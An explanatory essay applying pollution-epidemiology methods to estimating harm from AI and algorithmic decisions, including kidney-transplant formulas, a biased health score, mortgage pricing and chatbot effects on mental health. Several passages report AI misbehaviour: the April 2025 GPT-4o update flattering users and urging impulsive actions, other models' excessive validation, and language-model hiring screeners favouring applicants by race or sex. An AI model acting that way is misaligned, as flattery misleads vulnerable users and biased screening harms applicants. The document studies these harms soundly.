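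Surveys give only partial information about this mixture. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Advice could still change these people's decision, but the figure does not show which way they were leaning.

The control group in Bean's trial is the closest available measure of what people would do without a chatbot. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but with 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference of four percentage points in either direction. Among the two million people with urgent symptoms, a difference that size would mean 80,000 more or fewer people wrongly waiting. At an added risk of 1%, that would cause or prevent about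 800 serious injuries.

Under both mixtures, 480 injuries result from the assistant falling short of the standard, and fixing it would prevent them. Withdrawing the assistant would prevent injuries under mixture A but cause them under mixture B.

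## Audits of biased automated decisions

To estimate how many injuries bad advice caused, researchers have to estimate how many people followed it. They can skip that step when a program makes the decision itself, because an applicant it refuses doesn't get the loan. If the records survive, investigators can also re-run each case through a corrected rule and count much of what they would otherwise have to estimate.

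### Recalculating the wait for a kidney

Doctors estimate kidney function with the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), which they calculate from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the usual formulas also used race and gave Black patients a higher result, which made their kidneys look healthier. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 21% in an early formula and 16% in a later one. These formulas were easy to correct because they are ordinary arithmetic rather than AI.

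The adjustment affected transplants because patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time only when their eGFR reaches 20 or less, and waiting time largely decides who gets the next kidney. Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 20 without the adjustment. The later formula raises it to 23.2, so the patient does not qualify until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.2. For someone who loses 2 points a year, that delay is 1.4 years.

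The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for allocating organs, banned race-based formulas for transplant listing in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to review the records of patients already on their waiting lists. Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), a candidate qualifies if the hospital registered them as Black or African American and has a record of an eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, that was over 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or less without it. The network then moves the start of their waiting time back to the date of that result. One patient, Jazmin Evans, told Good Morning America that a letter in April 2023 had credited her with three and a half years of waiting time. Epidemiologists cannot identify individual victims of diesel exhaust in this way.

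By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a study led by Rohan Khazanchi. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate among everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly and in parallel, which suggests that something other than the policy caused the decline.

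The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the credited patients received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have received one without the credit, so that number does not measure the policy's effect.

Other patients did not lose out, which is a little surprising because a kidney can go to only one person. Khazanchi told Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that a growing supply of kidneys may explain this. Without that growth, the credits would mostly have changed who received a kidney. The old formula had mostly shifted kidneys from Black patients to others, so the loss to Black patients was larger than the net loss to all patients.

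Hospitals could credit only the patients whose old test results they could find. Obayemi and colleagues report that Northwestern Medicine in Chicago had 274 Black candidates to check. It credited 109 of them with a total of 298 years of waiting time. Another 26 already had a new kidney, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The hospital found no qualifying result for the remaining 104, either because the formula had not delayed them or because the proof was in another clinic's files.

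The national figures have the same gap. Oza reports that 27% of Black candidates received credit, but the 21,119 would be about 37% of the 56,000 Black candidates in the study, so the two figures must count candidates differently. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes separate research in which 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit, and the share varied between hospitals. Khazanchi warns that the policy favors people who had regular care, because someone whose kidneys failed before any diagnosis has no earlier results to recalculate. The count also leaves out everyone who died before 2023 and everyone whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

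Some credits may be too generous because they assume that a patient would have joined the list on the day of the first qualifying result, although referral and assessment take time. But the 51,061 years include only what hospitals could document, so the true loss could well be higher. OPTN has since tightened the rules, and from September 2025 hospitals must record which sources they search for old results and what they find.

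Nobody has measured how many deaths the formula caused. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits undoubtedly saved lives, but they had no comparison group. OPTN (2024) found that the death rate on the waiting list fell among Black candidates after the change, but it fell in every other group too.

### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The study used the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had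 3.8. Deleting race from the score's inputs could not have corrected this disparity, because the score never used race.

The score's developer had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. The score therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients.

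To estimate how many places this cost Black patients, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. Each swap replaced a White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next two in line were equally ill. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each predicting something different:

| How the top 3% are chosen | Black share of those chosen |
|---|---|
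| The original score | 17.7% |
| The original score after the swaps | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total costs | 14.1% |
| New model predicting costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| New model predicting active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% overstates what a better program could have achieved, because the swaps used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a real program has to predict them. A more realistic test compares the new model that predicts illness with the new model that predicts total costs, because the researchers trained both in the same way. Both tests are reasonable measures of the same bias, but the swaps give Black patients 288 more of every 1,000 places, more than twice the 126 they gain when the model predicts illness instead of total costs.

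The hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias in the scores. They could enroll patients with lower scores, and 19.2% of the people who joined the program were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

These data are now old. The developer responded to the study by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for finding this kind of fault, and reported that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased target. An audit for a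 badly chosen target may therefore not need millions of records.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much health the excluded patients lost. That would require multiplying the lost places by the benefit of a place:

Lost health = places lost × average benefit of a place to those who lost it

The study does not estimate the second factor. The researchers checked that the program had no large effect on patients' health measures within the year, since such an effect would have distorted their comparison. Benefits could still appear later, but estimating their size requires studies of other programs and patients, just as the diesel estimates take their risk per microgram from other studies. A full estimate would also subtract the benefit lost by the White patients who gave up their places.

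At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes and higher blood pressure, and the researchers note that gaps of that size imply death rates 30% and 7.6% higher, respectively. These figures describe how much sicker the Black patients already were, not how many deaths the score caused.

### Adding up small differences in interest

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared what different borrowers paid for American mortgages, because they had no corrected lending rule to run. This makes their study more like a cohort study of pollution. To avoid the most obvious confounder, default risk, they used loans for which a government-backed body bears the cost if the borrower defaults, so lenders have little reason of their own to charge riskier borrowers more. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than other borrowers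 of equivalent risk, and the researchers estimated the total cost at more than $450 million a year.

That total comes from a very small difference per loan. In slides for an earlier version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) calculated that an extra 0.01 percentage points on mortgage rates would cost Black and Latino borrowers $160 million a year, which implies about $1.6 trillion of debt:

Extra interest per year = debt × difference in rate

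$1.6 trillion × 0.0001 = $160 million

On that debt, $450 million works out to an average difference of about 0.028 percentage points, or $70 a year on a $250,000 loan. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different versions of the study. A borrower would hardly notice $70, and could not tell from one loan whether the difference was due to discrimination.

Such a small average difference could also have an innocent explanation. American borrowers can pay discount points, an upfront fee that lowers the interest rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a $200,000 loan at 5%, or at 4.75% for an extra $2,000 upfront. The lower rate saves $500 a year, so the two offers cost about the same after four years. If white borrowers were 11 percentage points more likely to pay the fee, their average rate would be about 0.028 percentage points lower, which matches the average difference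 above, even though the lender had treated everyone alike.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, tested this explanation with data on rates, points and fees for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. They found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and that the two differences offset each other. Lenders had offered both groups the same choices. This is strong evidence against treating the rate gap on those loans as a loss to minority borrowers, but it does not settle whether the gap was a loss on the other loans that Bartlett and colleagues studied, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee.

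Popick (2022) explains in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?* that before 2018, the main public data on US mortgages did not include credit scores or discount points. Using 2020 data that included both, Popick modeled rates and points together and still found differences in pricing. The dispute is therefore open, and $450 million is best read as an estimate that depends on how borrowers chose between rates and points. *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, calls this the "menu problem" and warns that it can lead some methods to false results.

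Even if the whole gap is discrimination, software did not necessarily cause it. For loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Bartlett and colleagues found similar gaps at online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, and at other lenders. For some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the online lenders had smaller gaps. The algorithms therefore did harm compared with equal pricing, but they did no additional harm, and sometimes reduced it, compared with the lenders they competed with.

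### Language models as recruiters

To test a language model for hiring bias, a researcher can invent two applicants who differ only in name and ask the model about both. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method to test fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model had to act as a hiring manager and decide, "yes" or "no", whether to offer an applicant a phone interview.

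Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 pairs ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The researchers had copied the design of a field experiment in which economists sent invented applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of white applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo was thus slightly more biased than those companies. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored white applicants. Nine favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. A second test, which varied the applicant's sex, gave a similar pattern:

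| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points for white applicants | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black applicants | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points for Black applicants | 0.2 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

An estimate of harm based on one model could therefore have the wrong sign when applied to its successor. The size of diesel exhaust's effect on health is disputed, but hardly anyone thinks the effect is beneficial.

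Llama-3.1-8B favored Black applicants by only 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). It chose only the Black applicant in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and only the white applicant in about 1,460. Death records could not show two such groups separately. Race probably does not explain all 3,643 differences, since a model that is sensitive to names might also treat two white applicants with different names differently.

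Gao and colleagues ran a simulation with fictional applicants. No employer had configured the models, and each model had to answer in one word. In a deployed system, an employer's instructions or a recruiter who reads the applications could widen the gap or remove it.

Other simulations have found bias in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with different wordings of the job advertisement. Wording that stressed assertiveness and independence lowered female applicants' scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered non-white applicants' scores much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. The main cause was an explicit label stating the applicant's race or sex. Gao's team did not use such labels, and many real applications lack them.

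*Linguistic Triggers* and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* measured different exposures, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither do they provide a single figure for "bias in AI hiring." *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) states the general problem in its subtitle, that the effects of the test itself rival those of demographic bias. The triage tests of ChatGPT had the same weakness.

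Audits of the software that employers actually use would be better evidence. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

### Choosing the fair rule

Every count of biased decisions depends on which definition of fairness investigators use. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) lists several common ones. Demographic parity requires a system to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the qualified people in each group. Equalized odds adds the requirement that it approve the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

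These definitions can conflict even when a system makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in group A but only 20 in group B would repay it:

| | Approve everyone who would repay | Approve 35 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 50 | 35 |
| Approved in group B | 20 | 35 |
| Refused in group A although they would repay | 0 | 15 |
| Approved in group B although they would not repay | 0 | 15 |

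Approving everyone who would repay satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Approving 35 from each group satisfies demographic parity but violates the other two. An auditor who uses equal opportunity as the reference finds no biased decisions in the first column, while one who uses demographic parity finds that 15 members of group B should have received loans. The second auditor would need a reason to lend to people who will not repay. Past discrimination might be one if it made group B poorer, but the auditor cannot settle that argument from the lending records.

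The health score involves the same choice, with real data. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so the score was nearly fair as a prediction of cost. It was clearly biased as a prediction of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues had a good reason to judge the score by illness, because the program was meant to help people with complex health needs. But the program was also meant to save money, and a hospital that cared only about savings could have defended the original score.

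Even the kidney formula had no single correct replacement. A task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended removing race in 2021, over objections from colleagues who considered the change unscientific. Hospitals may now use any eGFR formula that omits race (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). To show that a patient qualifies for credit, they may submit the old formula's result for a non-Black patient or recalculate with a new formula. The two methods can give different results for the same blood test, so a patient whose eGFR is close to 20 could gain more waiting time at one hospital than at another.

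### After the decision

Counting changed decisions is easier than measuring their effects on people's lives. If Black applicants send a million applications to employers that use a screener with GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, they lose about 21,000 interviews. If one interview in ten leads to a job, they lose 2,100 jobs. If the jobs pay $3,000 a month, the loss is about $19 million when each person spends three more months out of work, but only $3 million when each finds a similar job within two weeks. The 21,000 comes from the audit, but every later number is as uncertain as the added risk from a day's delay in seeking care. Because the jobs still exist, other applicants gain some of the income that these applicants lose.

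The harm from refusals may not add up the way harm from small doses of pollution does. Ten refusals could be far worse for one person than one refusal each for ten people, because someone every employer turns down has no income. If many employers use the same model, it may refuse the same applicants each time.

Re-running a decision also takes the recorded facts as given, though earlier unfairness may have shaped them. Obermeyer and colleagues mention research showing that Black patients have less trust in the health system, which may be one reason they use less care. If a biased score denies a patient help and the patient stops seeing doctors as a result, their medical costs may fall. A score that predicts costs would then rank them even lower the next year. An auditor who re-ran that year's decisions would start from the reduced costs and miss the harm that had already happened.

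## Population studies of AI exposure

An audit examines how a particular decision affected a person, whereas a cohort study starts with a group of people and so can reveal harm that nobody thought to audit, including harm that builds up over years. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose such studies for AI, using methods from air pollution research. They argue that existing experiments, which mostly test one task over a short period, are like studying diet by measuring a single meal.

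### Ambient and personal exposure

In pollution research, ambient exposure is the concentration in the air that everyone shares, and personal exposure is what one person breathes in. Parikh and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. **Ambient AI exposure** comes from the feeds, search rankings and institutional decisions that reach people whether or not they use AI. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still wait longer in an emergency department because a program ranked them as less urgent. **Personal AI exposure** is use that people choose, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom.

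Exposure to biased decisions is mostly ambient and exposure to degraded advice is mostly personal, though the two can overlap. For example, a person may choose to read health posts while an algorithm selects which ones appear. The distinction matters when choosing a comparison group, because people who avoid chatbots still have some exposure to AI.

Parikh's team would describe an individual's exposure by recording the person's access to devices and the internet, which AI tools they use, how much, for what purpose, and how far they depend on them. For institutions, the team would record the applicable regulations, platform rules such as safety filters, and properties of the model, such as how often the developer updates it. A count of hours alone would not distinguish a programmer who generates code all day from a teenager who talks to an AI companion all day.

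Parikh and colleagues illustrate this with a representative survey of 1,163 American adults, of whom 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 17% used AI for health, for example through symptom checkers. Health use was 30% among Black adults, 16% among White adults and 9% among Hispanic adults, though these groups were small. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Educated people are also healthier on average, so simply comparing users with non-users would make AI look good for health. Developers' logs cannot correct for this because they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only on cigarette buyers.

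### A study of chatbots and depression

As an example, the team outlines a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in teenagers. The researchers would enroll 13- to 17-year-olds who had never been diagnosed with depression and follow them for 12 months. They would measure chatbot use with questionnaires and with software that records which apps a phone runs. The outcome would be a new episode of depression, shown by a diagnosis or a high score on a standard questionnaire. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use and friendships.

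A study of whether AI use causes depression has to follow people over time, because a one-time survey cannot show which came first. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among daily AI users, 32.0% had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and similar traits, the odds were 1.29 times as high among daily users, which at these rates means a relative risk of about 1.2. If a tenth of America's roughly 270 million adults use AI daily and the link is entirely causal, AI would account for about 1.4 million cases of depression. But Perlis and colleagues stress that their data are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI, or with neither causing the other.

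Parikh and colleagues write that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Perlis's survey comes close, but its participants volunteered for online panels, and the researchers used quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the population.

Even in a cohort, mood and chatbot use can affect each other month by month. Suppose a teenager feels low in March, talks to a chatbot more in April and becomes depressed in May. Researchers should adjust for the low mood in March, because it may have caused both the heavier use and the depression. But if heavy chatbot use in February caused that low mood, adjusting for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. Parikh's team suggests methods designed for this problem, such as marginal structural models. These give more weight to people whose chatbot use was unusual given their history, so that low mood no longer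 predicts heavier use in the weighted data. The correction works only for causes researchers have measured.

### Where AI differs from polluted air

Fine particles change slowly enough that researchers could use a cohort enrolled in 1982 to estimate the risk from exhaust emitted in 2015, but a chatbot can change within weeks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run through the developer interface (API). In August, bad behaviors such as flattery outweighed good ones such as pushing back by about ten to one; in October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Results for the older GPT-4o hardly changed, so a difference in test setup probably does not explain the shift. A study that recorded only whether people used ChatGPT would average over the August and October versions.

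Parikh and colleagues answer that researchers should treat exposure as changing over time and use the changes as natural experiments. Researchers can date exposure even without a company's logs. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of the Character AI app to the version available when each user wrote. This approach is good enough for harm that appears within days or weeks, but not for delayed harm, because a ten-year study would describe products that nobody uses anymore.

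Users also receive different versions at the same moment. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash validated the user in 74% of replies through the programming interface but in 89% to 90% in the ordinary app. ChatGPT-5.3 showed no such gap. Chatbots also adapt to each person, which violates the usual assumption that everyone in the exposed group gets the same treatment. Parikh's team mainly proposes statistical methods for networks, which address people's influence on each other rather than differences between versions. A study can still measure an average effect despite these differences, just as a psychotherapy trial can measure an average benefit even though each patient hears something different. Predicting the effect of a different chatbot, or of the same one on different users, is much harder.

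The network methods do account for one person's use affecting others. Suppose that chatbot users at a school see their friends less and, as a result, become 3 points lonelier on some scale, while their friends who don't use chatbots become 2 points lonelier. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 1 point, although every student became at least 2 points lonelier. Comparing whole schools would avoid this error if some schools had much less exposure than others. Pollution researchers could compare dirty cities with clean ones, but a single model update can reach millions of people wherever they live. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing countries with different AI laws, though countries differ in many other ways that affect health.

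People often choose to use a chatbot because they already feel unwell or alone, whereas few people choose their city for its air. The proposed study would reduce this selection bias by excluding people with a previous diagnosis and adjusting for earlier mental health, but some would remain, because someone can be heading for depression before any questionnaire detects it. A natural experiment would handle this better, because exposure changes for reasons other than the user's choice.

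Finally, Parikh and colleagues accept that moderate AI use could help people while heavy use harms them. In that case, the arithmetic behind the diesel estimates would not work for AI. For small doses of exhaust, total harm can be estimated from total exposure, however that exposure is divided among people. But suppose that ten minutes a day with a chatbot lowers a person's loneliness score by 1 point, while two hours raises it by 4. Among 12 people, 120 minutes of daily use lowers the total score by 12 points if each person uses the chatbot for ten minutes, but raises it by 4 if one person accounts for all the use. The team proposes measuring the intensity and purpose of use in detail. This is necessary, but it means that a single national average will not be enough.

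### Studies that followed users over time

Most longitudinal studies so far concern companionship and loneliness rather than wrong answers. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who talked to AI characters on Character.AI, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. It did predict heavier later use, which was associated with lower well-being, but this indirect link was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Participants reported their later use and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led to the use. The chatbots may also have had different effects on the 743 people who did not answer the second survey.

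*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries, in which the apparent direction of the effect between chatbot use and loneliness depended on the questionnaire. Chatbot use predicted more loneliness when a single question measured emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports that students who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about socializing, which predicted more loneliness.

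*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit posts by 3,451 users of Replika, a companion app. It compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum with posts by similar people who didn't use the app. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased, but so did language about grief and about other people. The first forum post is an uncertain start date for any effect of the app, since some people may have joined the forum because their lives had just got worse.

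Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose their own exposure. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people or dependence on AI. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better than using none.

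*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) reports a trial in which 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with others in person. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use affects social life, since 84.4% of participants mainly used AI for productivity. But participants knew which group they were in, and some of the benefit may have come from attempting a two-week challenge. The trial also measured only the effect of AI use as a whole, while an estimate of excess harm needs the effect of faults in the AI's answers.

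### A flattering update in April 2025

Researchers could separate the effects of a fault from those of other AI use when the fault comes from a model change with known dates. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the earlier version on April 28, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

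OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so people could not seek it out or avoid it, much as buyers of cheating diesels did not know what their cars emitted. The company later withdrew the update, so any sudden effect should have faded. Researchers could compare the change among users while the update was live with the change among non-users, as the economists did for counties with more and fewer cheating diesels.

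Suppose, with invented figures, that after the update, emergency psychiatric visits rose from 50 to 54 per million users per day and from 30 to 31 per million non-users per day. The update would then account for 3 extra visits per million users per day.

The study would need data on which accounts had the new version and when, how much each person used it, and which of them then had a medical crisis. OpenAI holds the first two kinds of data, and hospitals and insurers hold the third. Linking these records would require users' consent or an intermediary that both sides trust. OpenAI has already studied use on a large scale. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), software classified more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months.

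OpenAI's records may contain an even better comparison. Before the release, the company ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. Companies normally choose such groups at random, so this was probably a randomized trial of exposure to flattery. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, which seemed to show that people liked the update, but it had no test for excessive flattery at that stage. Surveying both groups a few weeks later about their moods and decisions could have measured harm directly.

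No one appears to have published a study linking the April update to health or behavior outside ChatGPT. OpenAI made another change with a known date in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts by people who wanted the old model back, many of whom wrote as if grieving for a friend. The posts came from 381 accounts that had joined a protest, so they cannot show how the change affected everyone else.

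Outages work better for studying outcomes that change quickly. Lin Pengkai and two colleagues at Singapore Management University (SMU) studied eight ChatGPT outages that occurred during US stock-trading hours in 2023 and lasted about two hours on average. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, reports that trading volume fell by about 10%, though another SMU page gives a figure of about 6%. The decline began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders. A two-hour outage is too short for studying depression, but it might change how many people call a nurse. Outages also can't measure the excess harm from a faulty release, because they compare having the assistant with having none. Measuring that excess requires comparing a worse version with a better one, as the April update allows.

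Government bans last longer, but some people keep their access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, though the effects varied with experience. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of a national ban and software development, notes that people who get around a ban reduce its measured effect. For example, if losing ChatGPT lowers output by 4% but a quarter of users keep their access, the measured drop is 3%.

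### How many people a study needs

A natural experiment also has to be large enough. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't. With two groups of equal size, the number of events, such as deaths or hospital admissions, that each group needs is roughly

Events per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln RR)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving a small added risk makes the required number four times as large. If 100 in every 100,000 people have the event each year, the requirements are:

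| Relative risk | Events per group | Person-years per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 470 | 470,000 |
| 1.02 | 40,000 | 40 million |
| 1.0008 | 24 million | 24 billion |
| 1.00012 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion |

Detecting a relative risk of 1.02 would require a database about as large as the Medicare records. To detect a relative risk of 1.0008, researchers would have to follow everyone on Earth for about six years. The German Volkswagens had an even smaller average effect on cardiovascular deaths in Europe, with a relative risk of about 1.00012.

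The April update lasted about four days. If all 500 million users had it throughout, their exposure was about 5.5 million person-years, and at the rate in the table they would have had about 5,500 events. Even with health records for all of them and an equally long comparison period, researchers could reliably detect only a rise in events of about 5.5% or more. With records for 5 million users, the rise would have to be at least about 70% to be reliably detected.

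Studies can detect smaller effects when the outcome is more common. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI has reported, two groups of 5 million users would each include 7,500 such people, enough to detect a relative difference of about 5% between the groups. But a flattering model might encourage people to confide more, and the logs would then contain more signs of distress even if nobody felt worse. Outcomes recorded outside the chatbot are easier to trust, but they are rarer.

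A large sample does not prevent confounding either. A slightly higher share of smokers among chatbot users could by itself produce a relative risk of 1.02, and a study of 80 million people would measure that false effect very precisely.

### What it would take to borrow a coefficient

Measuring the Volkswagen effect directly would take billions of people, so pollution modelers estimated it from cohort studies. Those studies compared people whose air differed by amounts like 10 µg/m³, for which the pooled relative risk of death was 1.06. Detecting that takes only about 4,600 deaths per group. The modelers then scaled the result down by a factor of about 900, to the 0.011 µg/m³ that the German cars added. They could do this because a microgram is the same unit everywhere, many cohorts gave similar results, and the risk appears to rise in a roughly straight line at ordinary concentrations.

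AI researchers could do the same if they measured dose by the content of the replies rather than by hours of use or product name. The unit might be one reply that wrongly tells a person with an emergency to wait. An update would then change how many such replies people receive, while the harm from each one might stay about the same. Each serious fault would need its own coefficient, and each major illness probably would too. To estimate a coefficient, researchers would have to compare groups with very different doses, such as users of two versions, one of which made the mistake ten times as often as the other. They would then have to repeat the comparison with other models and in other countries.

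Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose a narrower measure for hospitals and clinics: the probability that a medical encounter involving AI leads to an outcome of at least a given severity within a set time. Each estimate would apply to one task and one model version, and would be adjusted for how ill the patients were. It could warn a hospital that its results were getting worse after an update, but each new version would need a new estimate. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker caution that the measure does not show how much of the harm AI caused without a valid comparison group.

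No one has yet estimated a coefficient for AI like those that pollution modelers use. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots and well-being, concludes that harms such as dependence are documented in some subgroups but "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects". Part of the reason is that ChatGPT is only four years old, whereas the American Cancer Society cohort had run for 16 years when Pope's team analyzed its deaths. The larger obstacle is that AI companies keep their logs private, while governments publish readings from air monitors. Parikh and colleagues therefore call for mandatory data sharing that protects privacy, and for registries of AI exposure modeled on those for drug side effects.

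Even with better data, an effect measured under intense exposure might not scale down to occasional exposure, an extrapolation that failed badly in the persuasion experiment. The first usable coefficients will probably be for common outcomes that result quickly from a single AI answer, such as putting off a visit to an emergency department.

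## How harm estimates are used in regulation and in court

Air pollution researchers have the coefficients that AI researchers lack, but the main American regulator no longer uses them to estimate harm in dollars. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency limited nitrogen oxide emissions from new gas turbines, which power many electricity plants. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) said it was no longer putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. For decades it had calculated that value mostly by multiplying the number of deaths a rule would avoid by the value of a statistical life.

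### A health benefit without a price

EPA will keep reporting tons of emissions, without putting a dollar value on their health effects, until it is confident enough in its models to do so. It said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". The uncertainties it listed include the concentration-response function, the value of an avoided death, and the assumption that risk rises linearly with exposure. It especially criticized its own shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, because the harm from a ton depends on the local air and on how many people live nearby.

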